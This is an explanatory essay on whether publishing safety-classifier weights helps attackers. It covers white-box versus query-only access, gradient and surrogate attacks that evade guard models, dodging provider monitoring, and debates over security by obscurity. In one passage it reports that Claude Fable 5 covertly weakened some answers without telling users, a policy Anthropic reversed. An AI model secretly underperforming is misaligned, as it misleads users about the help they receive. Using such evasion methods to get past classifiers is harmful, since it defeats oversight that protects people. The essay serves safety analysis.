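# Does publishing the weights of AI safety classifiers help attackers?

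## Safety classifiers, published weights and what an attacker can see

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels text as safe or unsafe according to a content policy. It runs alongside a main AI system and checks what users type, what the system answers, or both. The main system is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, which writes text by predicting the next word or word fragment. If the classifier labels text unsafe, the chatbot refuses, stops its answer partway or passes the exchange on for a further check.

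Some developers publish their classifiers' weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so that anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. Others keep the weights private and offer the classifier only as an online service or as a hidden part of their own chatbot. Critics of publication worry that it gives attackers a copy to practise on. But attackers sometimes get past private classifiers too, so the question is how much the weights add, which depends on how the classifiers work and what an outsider can observe.

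Most classifiers learn their policy from examples. Developers label thousands of texts safe or unsafe under a written policy and train the model until it reproduces the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the model never receives the policy itself, so changing the policy means training again. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI published so that others could use a method it had developed for itself, take the policy as an input alongside the text and reason their way to a verdict. This makes them more flexible, but the reasoning takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

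### Before the main model, after it, or both

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-sided arrangement as a rule with two scores. An input classifier scores the user's query from 0 to 1, an output classifier scores the chatbot's response the same way, and the deployer (whoever runs the system) sets a threshold for each score. The user receives the response only if both scores are below their thresholds.

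Checking only the input can miss harmful answers, because a prompt that looks harmless can still draw one out. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for adding an output guard. Checking the output is also difficult, because chatbots display their answers as they write them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic handled this in its first constitutional classifiers. The output classifier computes a new score at every token (a word or word fragment), and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold.

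That output classifier received the answer without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that exploited this gap, and replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and answer together. It cost about 50% more to run, so they added a cheaper classifier that screens all traffic and passes roughly a tenth of it to the exchange classifier. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a private reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then reviews. An attacker who beats one classifier, published or not, may still be stopped by another or by the main model, which is also trained to refuse.

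### How a score becomes a verdict

Many guard models are language models that answer a fixed question about a text, and before they write the answer they compute a raw score for each possible word. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, set out the usual conversion. Write u for the raw score of "unsafe" and s for the raw score of "safe". The probability that the text is unsafe is then

p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

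and the system blocks the text if p is at or above a threshold t. With u = 2 and s = 1, p comes to 0.73. A deployer with t = 0.5 blocks that text and a deployer with t = 0.8 lets it through. Plenty of users never touch the threshold. In its comparison of guards, *DARWIN* (2026) marks a text unsafe when Google's ShieldGemma gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No", which amounts to t = 0.5, and for Meta's Llama Guard 3 it simply takes the word the model writes.

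A lower threshold makes the system stricter, so it misses less harm but wrongly blocks more users. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a classifier with a middle label, "controversial", which a deployer can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The report gives each mode an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were harmful. On ToxicChat, a test set of user queries to a chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another test set, Aegis, the same weights scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, because the two sets differ in how strictly they define harm. Ding and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2% from the strict level to the loose one, even after they fitted a separate threshold for each level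 of strictness.

Developers of working products care a lot about false alarms. Sharma and colleagues report that a chatbot with their improved classifiers refused over 95% of a set of attempted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. An earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, refused far more. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 3% and 6% on three test sets that NVIDIA assumes to be entirely harmless. Out of a million harmless messages, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would block 500 and a rate of 6% would block 60,000.

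An attack success rate, the share of harmful test items that get past a defence under stated conditions, therefore means little without the false-alarm rate beside it. McKenzie and colleagues set every defence they tested to refuse 15% of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high and favourable to the defender. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An attack that fails against a defence set to refuse 15% of harmless queries might well succeed against the same defence set to refuse 0.1%.

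### The main classifiers in late 2026

New research still uses several 2025 models as yardsticks. *PGuard* (2026), from November, compares its method with Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, among others. The main classifiers with published weights are these (a model's parameters are its individual weights, so their number measures its size):

- Llama Guard, from Meta, has gone through four generations since 2023; NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes the latest, a 12-billion-parameter model for text and images that names the categories a text violates.
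- ShieldGemma, from Google, comes in three sizes for text, with a separate model for images, as Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* sets out.
- Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes in three sizes up to 8 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects.
- gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI, comes in a 20b and a 120b version, and OpenAI says the larger fits on a single data-centre chip.
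- YuFeng-XGuard, from 2026, explains its verdicts and accepts custom risk categories, according to the comparison in *TRACE* (2026).
- Granite Guardian 4.1, from IBM, is an 8-billion-parameter model that Ollama, a library of downloadable models, dates to April 2026.
- Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, from NVIDIA, labels the prompt and the response separately and accepts a custom policy.
- HaloGuard 1.0 is an open version of the constitutional-classifier approach for screening prompts, which Sangameswaran, S and Lenin (2026), in *HaloGuard 1.0*, put at about a tenth of the size of the leading open guards.
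- Shieldstral, which Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced in August, takes its policy as a plain yes-or-no question and returns a continuous score.

Three closed systems matter most for comparison:

- Azure Prompt Shields, from Microsoft, looks for attempts to manipulate a model, whether in a user's prompt or hidden in a document.
- OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service that checks text and images against a list of harm categories.
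- Anthropic's constitutional classifiers guard its Claude models, and learn from synthetic examples that a language model generates from written lists of permitted and forbidden content.

### Verdict only, verdict with score, full weights

These products give outsiders very different amounts of information. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. An attacker with the least access sees only the final output, such as "blocked" or "allowed". Prompt Shields works this way. Microsoft documents two true-or-false values, one for whether the service detected an attack and one for whether it filtered the text. An attacker with more access also sees scores. According to OpenAI's documentation, its moderation endpoint returns a flag and, for each harm category, a number between 0 and 1. Both are forms of query-only, or black-box, access.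 An attacker with white-box access has the weights, and with them the model's internal states, exact scores and gradients.

McKenzie and colleagues add that it matters whether an attacker can test each part of the system separately. An attacker whose request fails may not know whether the input classifier, the main model or the output classifier stopped it. When the paper was written, the Claude Opus 4 API gave no direct access to the classifiers, but it let users work out which part had stopped a request.

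A gradient, calculated from the weights, shows which small changes to an input would move the classifier's score most. Suppose a prompt scores 0.95 and the classifier's threshold is 0.5. An attacker who sees only verdicts might change one word, then another, and get "blocked" both times. The first change may have lowered the score to 0.7 and the second raised it to 0.99, but the verdict stays the same until a change brings the score below the threshold. An attacker who sees scores learns whether each change helped and by how much, one query at a time. The gradient estimates the effect of changes at every position in the text at once. If the prompt has 50 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 50,000, testing every way to swap a single token would take about 2.5 million queries, but one gradient calculation gives a rough ranking of all the swaps.

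The ranking is rough because a gradient describes tiny, continuous changes, and replacing one word with another is a jump. The estimate can be badly wrong after a jump. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. They also note that one well-known gradient method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to tune a string of 20 tokens. A private copy may therefore be as useful to an attacker as the gradient. Queries on the attacker's own machine take computing time but nobody else sees them, whereas a hosted service would have 256,000 requests in its logs.

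An attacker can't read the classifier's threshold from the published weights, because the deployer sets it and can fit it to private data. With gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, an attacker can't read the policy text from the weights either, because the deployer writes it and supplies it at runtime.

### Three kinds of deployment

How far a published classifier helps an attacker depends on what the target system actually runs.

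If a deployer runs the published weights unchanged, an attacker can run the same model privately and get the same score for a text as the live system gives, provided the attacker also reproduces any policy text and formatting the deployer adds. Yang and colleagues counted 335,571 downloads of Llama Guard 3 in March 2025, and over a million of a variant of Aegis, another open safety classifier. Downloads are a poor measure of deployments, because one engineer can download a model many times and a large company needs to download it only once. But with figures this high, unchanged use is probably not rare.

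A deployer may instead train the published weights further on its own data and run the resulting private variant. Yang and colleagues argue that this is often more practical than building a guard from scratch. The attacker then has a model related to the target, and its usefulness depends on how far the extra training moved the line between safe and unsafe. Nobody outside the company can measure this shift directly. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner may be a looser example, since OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open implementation of the approach behind it but doesn't say how similar the two sets of weights are.

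The target may instead be a closed model unrelated to the published classifier, such as one of the classifiers Anthropic trained from its own Claude models. The attacker can then use the published classifier only as a surrogate, a stand-in that they fully control. An attack that works on the surrogate is useful only if it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

### Marginal help

The quantity to estimate in each kind of deployment is marginal help:

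marginal help = attack success rate with the weights − attack success rate without them, at the same budget

In an invented example, an attacker has 100 harmful test items and a fixed budget of time and money. The attacker gets 60 items past the classifier without the weights and 66 with them. Publication therefore raises the success rate by 6 percentage points, or 10% of the starting rate. A headline that the attack "succeeds 66% of the time with published weights" would be true but almost useless for judging the effect of publication, because the attack already succeeds 60% of the time without them.

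The 6-point gain could also easily be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is nearly 7 points if the two attackers drew separate samples of 100 items.

Comparing attackers "at the same budget" can miss a difference in how quickly they succeed. If both attackers would reach 66 items in a month, but the one with the weights would get there in a day, a month-long experiment would find no marginal help from the weights, while a day-long one might find a lot. A result from a single budget can therefore overstate or understate how much the weights help.

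Detection risk is harder to quantify. OpenAI's documentation for the moderation endpoint suggests that developers use its results to intervene with accounts that submit flagged content. If a service closes an account after, say, 20 blocked attempts, an attacker who has to practise on the live system may lose access before finding anything that works. An attacker with the weights can develop an attack privately first. Laboratory experiments without account closures will therefore tend to understate how much the weights help attackers, at least where the deployer monitors its logs and the privately developed attack still works on the live system.

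The starting rate matters because most attackers need only one success. If attempts are independent, going from 60% to 66% cuts the expected number of tries from about 1.7 to 1.5, a barely noticeable change. The same 6-point increase on a 1% starting rate cuts it from 100 to about 14. Some real defences have far lower starting rates. Cunningham and colleagues had paid testers attack Anthropic's older classifiers using only queries, and counted a serious break whenever one attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 such breaks in 695,000 queries, about one in 53,000. Against the exchange classifier they found 2 in 226,000. Two breaks are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at rates near these, one extra percentage point of success per query would cut the expected number of queries from tens of thousands to about a hundred.

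## The argument that published weights help attackers

People who want developers to keep classifier weights private believe this marginal help is large. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in late October 2025, and within days *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), an article in the business magazine Fortune, reported objections to the release. "Making these models open-source can help attackers as well as defenders," said David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Mila research institute. Krueger expected the release to make it "easier to develop approaches to bypassing the classifiers and other similar safeguards".

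Nolan writes that OpenAI risks sharing the blueprints to its security gates. A working copy of the gate would be a closer comparison, since weights are hard to read but easy to test attacks against. Nolan adds that attackers can use software to try hundreds of thousands of prompts, and that prompts that work on open models sometimes work on closed ones too.

McKenzie and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave similar advice after building layered defences and breaking them. To stop attackers from preparing an attack on a stand-in, they advise developers not to publish the weights of a live system's classifiers or of "close siblings", and not to let outsiders query them through a service like OpenAI's moderation endpoint. They also suggest making the live classifier hard to imitate by training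 it on private data or starting from a base model that outsiders don't have.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers keep "strict separation" between the filters they run in production and publicly available models. A company could follow this advice and still publish a classifier, as long as it guarded its chatbot with an unrelated one. The researchers released their own defence pipeline so that others could study it.

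### What a private copy gives an attacker

The most immediate benefit of published weights to attackers is access to exact classifier scores. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving these scores to testers from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic found that the scores helped the testers refine their attacks and better target their exploration. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also credits "non-public tooling and safeguard details" from Anthropic and OpenAI with helping its work.

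But Anthropic gave the testers the scores along with design documents, records of known vulnerabilities and versions of its models without safeguards. Neither organisation estimates how many of the breaks the testers would have found without the scores. Anthropic doesn't list the classifiers' weights among the things it shared, so the episode is evidence about access to scores, which a moderation endpoint can also reveal.

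McKenzie and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much compute attackers save when an input classifier returns scores instead of only verdicts. Their automated search ran for 1,024 rounds and took 3.5 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, with verdicts, and ran for 512 rounds and took half an hour with scores. The researchers attribute the sevenfold difference in time to the shorter prompt of the classifier that returned scores, which made each check faster. They also chose the number of rounds in advance, expecting scores to make each round more productive, so even the halving of rounds reflects their judgement and not a measurement.

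A private copy also lets the attacker practise unseen. Based on the settings McKenzie and colleagues list, one verdict-only run made roughly 260,000 checks (1,024 rounds of 16 candidates, each tested on 16 prompts). An attack prepared on a stand-in needed only 40 queries to the real target for each harmful request, which the researchers say monitoring would be less likely to catch. The 40 queries exclude the checks they made on the target's components to choose which prepared attacks to carry over.

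Several defences depend on attackers using the provider's system. A May 2025 report by Anthropic on its safeguards lists offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside real-time classifiers. If an attacker practises against published weights on their own computer, the provider has no failed attempts to study. The provider still receives the finished attack when the attacker uses it, and can learn from it if anyone recognises it.

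Publication is also permanent. If OpenAI withdrew gpt-oss-safeguard, every downloaded copy would keep working, with the same flaws. A developer can replace a closed classifier for everyone at once, as Anthropic did in 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and on 12 June the US government responded to their report with export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored access on 1 July. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

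The developer of a published classifier could train a fix just as quickly, but its customers would have to install it, and attackers could download the new version on the same day. In the meantime, customers who hear about the flaw can, for example, lower the threshold or, with gpt-oss-safeguard, rewrite the policy. The Fable 5 case is also awkward for advocates of withholding weights, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass by prompting the live model, with no published weights to practise on.

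A flaw in a classifier is more valuable to attackers when many companies use the same one. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $1,000 on computing for their verdict-only attack, not counting considerable trial and error. If an attacker spent the same and 200 companies ran the classifier unchanged, the search would cost $5 per target. If each company had trained its own variant, the attacker might have to spend closer to $1,000 on each.

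It is less clear how far this applies to gpt-oss-safeguard, because each company writes its own policy and an attack that exploits one company's wording may fail against another's. Nolan describes a more worrying attack, a prompt that makes the classifier ignore its policy altogether, which might work whatever the policy says.

### The classifier as an automatic scorer

An attacker can also use a published classifier against another system. Someone who automatically generates thousands of attempts against a chatbot needs to know which ones are getting closer to succeeding. Reading 10,000 answers at a minute each would take a person about 167 hours. The classifier can score all the answers for harmfulness on the attacker's own computer, and the attacker can then keep the attempts that scored highest and vary them.

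A general-purpose model would do much of this work without a published classifier. McKenzie and colleagues needed a judge to count their own successes, and they used OpenAI's GPT-4o with a scoring prompt instead of a guard model. They also found, to their surprise, that Google's general-purpose Gemma 2, with a few worked examples in its prompt, was a better classifier than any of the purpose-built guards they tested. One of those guards was ShieldGemma, which Google made by training the same Gemma 2 model further, so an attacker would still have had Gemma 2 if Google had withheld ShieldGemma.

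The same holds for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that it was made by further training the gpt-oss models, whose weights were already public. The Gemma comparison is limited because it measured how well each model blocked attacks, which is related to, but not the same as, how well its scores would steer a search. A small guard model also takes less compute to run, and a hosted general model may refuse the task or its provider may log it, though nothing is logged when the model is downloaded.

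General-purpose models are much worse at predicting a particular classifier's mistakes than at judging harm, so an attacker who wants to get past Llama Guard needs Llama Guard itself, or a closely related classifier, to practice on. The attacker also needs a separate model to judge whether the text is harmful, because a low score from the target classifier might mean either that the attack fooled it or that the text is harmless. To avoid a similar problem, McKenzie and colleagues removed the text meant to fool the output classifier before GPT-4o judged the responses, in case it fooled GPT-4o as well. The case for withholding weights therefore depends mostly on the classifier's value as a practice target, and its use as a scorer adds little.

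### Hiding the verdict as well

In June 2026 Anthropic took the same reasoning further and hid a safeguard's verdicts from users. Claude Fable 5 openly passed flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. For requests about building advanced language models, it weakened its answers without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

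Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation, which made an unusually plain case for withholding: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic said that making them robust takes time, whereas it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly with few false alarms. It then called this "the wrong tradeoff".

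An essay on the episode, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), explains why hiding the verdict could work. Many automated attacks improve by trying a prompt, seeing whether the system flags it, and adjusting. A slightly worse answer is a much less useful signal than a refusal. The essay also questions why Anthropic didn't use silence against cyberattacks, where the stakes seem higher, if it gives better protection. It adds that silence also hurts the defender, because users can't report false alarms they can't see, and such reports had helped Anthropic make its classifiers more accurate.

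This drawback comes from hiding a classifier's verdicts. Chatbot users lose nothing they could see when the developer keeps the weights private, so Anthropic's reversal is a weak argument for publishing weights. The reversal does show that Anthropic treats some openness as compatible with security. In July, the company published a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's classifiers should block and allow, but kept the classifiers themselves closed.

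### What the argument takes for granted

The case for withholding weights depends on there being attackers who can use the weights but would fail without them. Robert Trager, codirector of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that "determined jailbreakers are likely to be successful anyway". His group had accidentally found a method that bypassed the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. If that figure held for every target, the weights could raise a determined attacker's success rate by at most about 5 percentage points.

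The article gives no details of the method, so it's unclear which safeguards and kinds of request the figure covers. The figure seems at odds with the results for Anthropic's older classifiers, where paid testers achieved 13 serious breaks in 695,000 queries, although the two figures measure different things. The weights might still save a determined attacker time, and experiments that attack the same classifier with and without the weights test this directly.

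Only one skilled person needs to find a jailbreak if that person shares it. Anthropic's July post includes a draft scale for jailbreak severity that scores how easily an attacker could obtain a technique separately from how much skill it takes to use. A technique that is already public gets the top score for ease of obtaining it, and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero. Publishing a classifier's weights could reduce the time needed to find such a technique.

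Advocates of withholding also assume that the classifier is what prevents the harm. An attacker who gets past it may still meet the main model's own refusals, or gain nothing that a weaker, freely available model wouldn't have provided. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon bypass are an example of the second case. Several less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit them. Anthropic was assessing a flaw in its own product, but it named the models, so others can check. Finding out whether a bypass leads to harm requires testing the whole system, not just the classifier, and checking whether the content that gets through is still useful to the attacker. Malware research is a good place to look for such evidence, because a malicious program altered to fool a detector still has to run.

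The points about recall and shared flaws depend on many deployers running the published copy and being slow to replace it. Some widely used spam filters have had public rules for decades while their maintainers kept updating them. The deployers of AI classifiers who are most exposed are probably small companies. OpenAI guards its own products with a private model, and in some recent launches has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, another of the experts in Nolan's article, thinks OpenAI probably considers the risk to its own main models low, because it has other safeguards and teams of people testing them. He also expects gpt-oss-safeguard to be useful to small firms that couldn't train such a model themselves. Those firms may otherwise have a weaker filter or none, so the published classifier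 is worth having even if attackers can study it.

Krueger's point about "other similar safeguards" and the advice about close siblings both depend on attacks transferring from published classifiers to private ones. Researchers can measure how often this happens by developing attacks on one classifier and trying them on another.

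## The argument that security should not rest on secrecy

Security researchers generally distrust advice to hide how a defence works. They call this "security by obscurity" and object that a defence which relies on attackers' ignorance fails as soon as attackers learn how it works. The objection goes back to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) translates the second as saying that a cipher "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble".

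### What Kerckhoffs asked for

When Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* that security should not rest on secrecy, he meant the secrecy of the tables, codebooks and machines that people need to use a cipher. The key still has to stay secret. So many officers would carry the other materials that the enemy might capture a set in any battle, even if nobody in the army was a traitor. He wrote that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns.

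Secret systems can also be weaker than their owners believe. Kerckhoffs told of a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to read it without the key, and the officer did so in a few hours. Kerckhoffs blamed such misplaced confidence partly on the lack of serious published work on codebreaking. He wanted the army to adopt only a method that it could teach openly in its military schools and that neighbouring countries would be free to copy.

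Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents should be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the preface to an English reprint, remark that people often forget the part about changing the key. Petitcolas combines the two requirements into a general rule that a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace, because every secret is a possible point of failure. Kerckhoffs thought it essential that users could change keys, but warned against relying on key changes in the confusion of a long campaign.

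In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made this idea a principle of computer security, called "open design". Levchenko (2017) reproduces the passage, which begins "The design should not be secret", in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design, rather than on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening the protection, and sceptical users can check for themselves that it is good enough. The two scientists also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

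A footnote describes a dissenting view associated with military security. Most dissenters accepted that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance, but some would still have kept the design secret because secrecy can make a break-in much more expensive and, above all, riskier for the intruder. This is close to the argument that withholding a classifier's weights forces attackers to practise where somebody may notice.

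### Carrying the rule over to AI

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers could learn from this history. They concede that hiding a system technically helps protect it, because attackers must first work out what they are attacking. But they argue that relying mainly on secrecy gives owners a false sense of security, and that decades of experience show secrecy indirectly makes systems less robust.

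Their advice for AI is mostly about practices. Developers should state which threats a system does and does not protect against. Outside researchers should be able to examine systems and report flaws without legal trouble. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid the work this requires, and some researchers have had to redact their findings. For technologies that people can neither understand nor avoid, they also want regulators, standards bodies or similar institutions to provide grounds for trust.

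A company could do nearly all of this for a safety classifier without releasing its weights. It could publish the false-alarm rate, say what access its testers had, and promise not to sue people who report ways to bypass it. Hall and colleagues say their paper is about transparency, not how to secure AI systems, and that the security community's principles don't require disclosing every detail. Their paper is therefore fairly weak support for publishing weights.

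They also describe a problem that they think has no good counterpart in security research. Many AI systems, including the guardrails that developers add after training, optimise a measurable stand-in for what people want. People who know the measure can game it, so full disclosure can make the system less effective. A safety classifier's score is such a measure. Weights may also reveal some of the text a classifier was trained on, which matters if that text includes users' conversations.

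Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applied open design more directly to machine-learning models, arguing that hiding a model does little for the defender because an insider may leak it, someone may recover it from a device that runs it, or an attacker may train a copy from its answers. Much of the research at the time dealt with image classifiers, and an attacker can usually alter an image much more freely than a request that still has to make sense, so the claim that secrecy helps little needs new evidence for text.

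There is better evidence that secrets get out. Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, recall that the source code of Diebold voting machines reached the internet and contained serious flaws. When parts of Microsoft's Windows NT code leaked, someone published an attack based on it within days. Open-source advocates cite such cases to show that secrecy doesn't last, but the Windows leak also suggests that secrecy had been protecting the system, since the flaw was presumably there before the leak.

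### Who finds the flaw first

Opposition to obscurity has rested mainly on experience. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (October 2026), Park and Park try to give it a theoretical basis. They use game theory to examine one argument against secrecy, that criminals tend to learn of a closed system's flaws before the people who would fix them. Sunoo Park also co-wrote the 2025 paper on AI transparency, so the two works are not independent.

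The simplest version has two hackers and two systems. A good hacker reports a flaw so that the owner can fix it, and a bad hacker exploits or sells it. The systems are identical except that examining the closed one costs an amount k and examining the open one costs nothing. Each hacker chooses one system to study, and whoever first finds a flaw "wins" that system. If several hackers study the same system, the chance that hacker i wins is

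p_i = w(s_i) / (w(s_1) + ... + w(s_n))

where s is a hacker's skill and the weight w rises with skill. Winning is worth V_G to a good hacker and V_B to a bad one. V_B is larger, because exploiting a serious flaw usually pays much better than reporting it.

A hacker chooses the closed system if V × (p_closed − p_open) is greater than k, where V is the value of winning, p is the chance of winning and k is the cost of looking. Suppose k is 10, and winning is worth 20 to a good hacker (V_G) and 100 to a bad one (V_B). The good hacker will choose the closed system only if the chance of winning there is more than 50 percentage points higher, perhaps because there are fewer rivals. The bad hacker needs a difference of only more than 10 points. If the difference is 30 points, the bad hacker chooses the closed system and an equally skilled good hacker stays with the open one. The cost of looking therefore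 keeps more good hackers than bad ones away from the closed system.

Park and Park prove that if a bad hacker's reward is at least twice the cost of looking, a flaw found in the closed system is more likely to have been found by a bad hacker than a flaw found in the open one. This doesn't rule out that nobody looks at the closed system, in which case secrecy has worked. Their larger models have many systems and many hackers, and individual rewards tend to be higher for bad hackers. If there are enough hackers, and bad ones are more likely to have very large rewards, bad hackers are more likely to win closed systems than open ones, and good hackers are less likely to. This may not take very many hackers. If on average five hackers choose a system independently, the chance that nobody looks at it is below 0.7%.

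Some of the game's assumptions fit safety classifiers poorly. The game ends when someone finds a flaw, and Park and Park don't model what happens next, though they note that AI tools already find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Fixes to a published classifier also reach its users slowly, so even if a good hacker finds a flaw first, that may protect nobody for months.

Being first also matters less when there are many flaws. Park and Park deal with this by repeating the game until hackers have found all the flaws, but a classifier probably never reaches that point. If a classifier has 1,000 equally findable weaknesses and the developer has repaired 20 that outsiders reported, a weakness that an attacker finds at random has a 98% chance of still working. If there were only 25 weaknesses, the chance would be 20%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, partly because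 one repair can remove a whole family of bypasses, as Anthropic's retrained Fable 5 classifier did for the technique Amazon reported.

Their definition of openness also includes promising not to sue researchers and paying them for what they find, as well as publishing the inner workings. By that definition, a company that keeps its weights private but pays outsiders to attack the live system is partly open. The model supports making it easier for good hackers to look for flaws. Publishing weights is only one way to do that, and it helps bad hackers look just as much.

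### Pavlovic's case for obscurity

Pavlovic (2011) disputes Kerckhoffs's principle in *Gaming security by obscurity*. Poker players hide both their cards and their habits, such as how often they bluff. Kerckhoffs and his successors treat security as a game in which only the cards are hidden. Pavlovic argues that security is closer to real poker, and that defenders will do better if they study their opponents' habits and hide their own.

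The paper illustrates this with a toy model of two armies that have equal forces spread along their borders. A defender who retreats into a round fortress and only reacts to attacks will lose, because the attacker surrounds the fortress, sees where the defence is thinnest and pushes there. A defender who gives up a little ground can draw the attacker in and observe them, and wins in the long run if they started with enough territory. The result depends on the attacker taking every bait, which Pavlovic acknowledges is unrealistic.

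Pavlovic's second idea is that some attacks are easy to carry out but hard to think of. A flawed system could be safe, even with public code, until somebody invented the attack. This protection is probably shrinking. Park and Park report that AI tools have made finding software flaws far more efficient and have let people with less expertise do it.

Pavlovic agrees with the critics of obscurity that programs are hard to hide. Encrypted data can stay unread, but a disguised program still has to run, and people who can run it can usually work out what it does. Film companies had this problem with DVDs because each disc had to carry the key that unlocked it, so an attacker only had to learn where to look. A classifier installed on users' phones would have the same problem. A classifier on the developer's servers is better protected, since attackers can send it text but never have a copy of the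 program.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Park and Park accept that hiding a system makes it harder to attack, and Pavlovic accepts that attackers can get the code. Pavlovic's game has one attacker and one defender, with no well-meaning outsiders whom secrecy could deter. Park and Park's game depends on those outsiders, but the system's owner doesn't act, watch for attacks or learn from them. The dispute is therefore over whether a defender learns more by watching attacks on a closed system or from outsiders' reports about an open one.

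The answer probably differs between companies. Anthropic reads its logs, pays testers and can retrain its classifiers, so it is fairly close to Pavlovic's adaptive defender. A small company that runs a downloaded classifier and never looks at its logs learns nothing from attackers, so outsiders' reports may be its only way to improve the classifier.

### Weights are not a key

A classifier's weights fail Petitcolas's test that a secret should be small and easy to replace, so a developer cannot justify hiding them by comparing them to a cipher's key, which nobody objects to keeping secret. A cipher key is often 128 bits long, or 16 bytes. The largest Qwen3Guard model has 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, a billion times as much.

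A cipher key is easier to replace than a classifier, and this matters more than their difference in size. A new key takes a moment to generate, and nothing a thief learned from the old one helps with future messages. A new classifier takes days or weeks to train and test, and if its training data are similar to the old one's, it will probably repeat many of the same mistakes. Papernot observes that different models often share a large part of their errors, so a thief who had studied the old weights would keep some of the advantage.

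Cryptographers can publish everything about a cipher except the key because they design it so that its security depends only on the key. A classifier's weights combine the design with the secret. Training stores what the classifier has learned about the policy in the same numbers as its mistakes, and no one knows how to publish one without the other.

Classifiers also inherently make errors. One that misses 1% of harmful requests might be excellent, whereas a cipher that let strangers read 1% of messages would be useless. Kerckhoffs's first requirement was that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, and his second only makes sense for a cipher that meets the first. Nobody has shown that a classifier meets it. Applied strictly, his rules imply that a classifier should not be the only protection for anything important, whether or not its weights are public.

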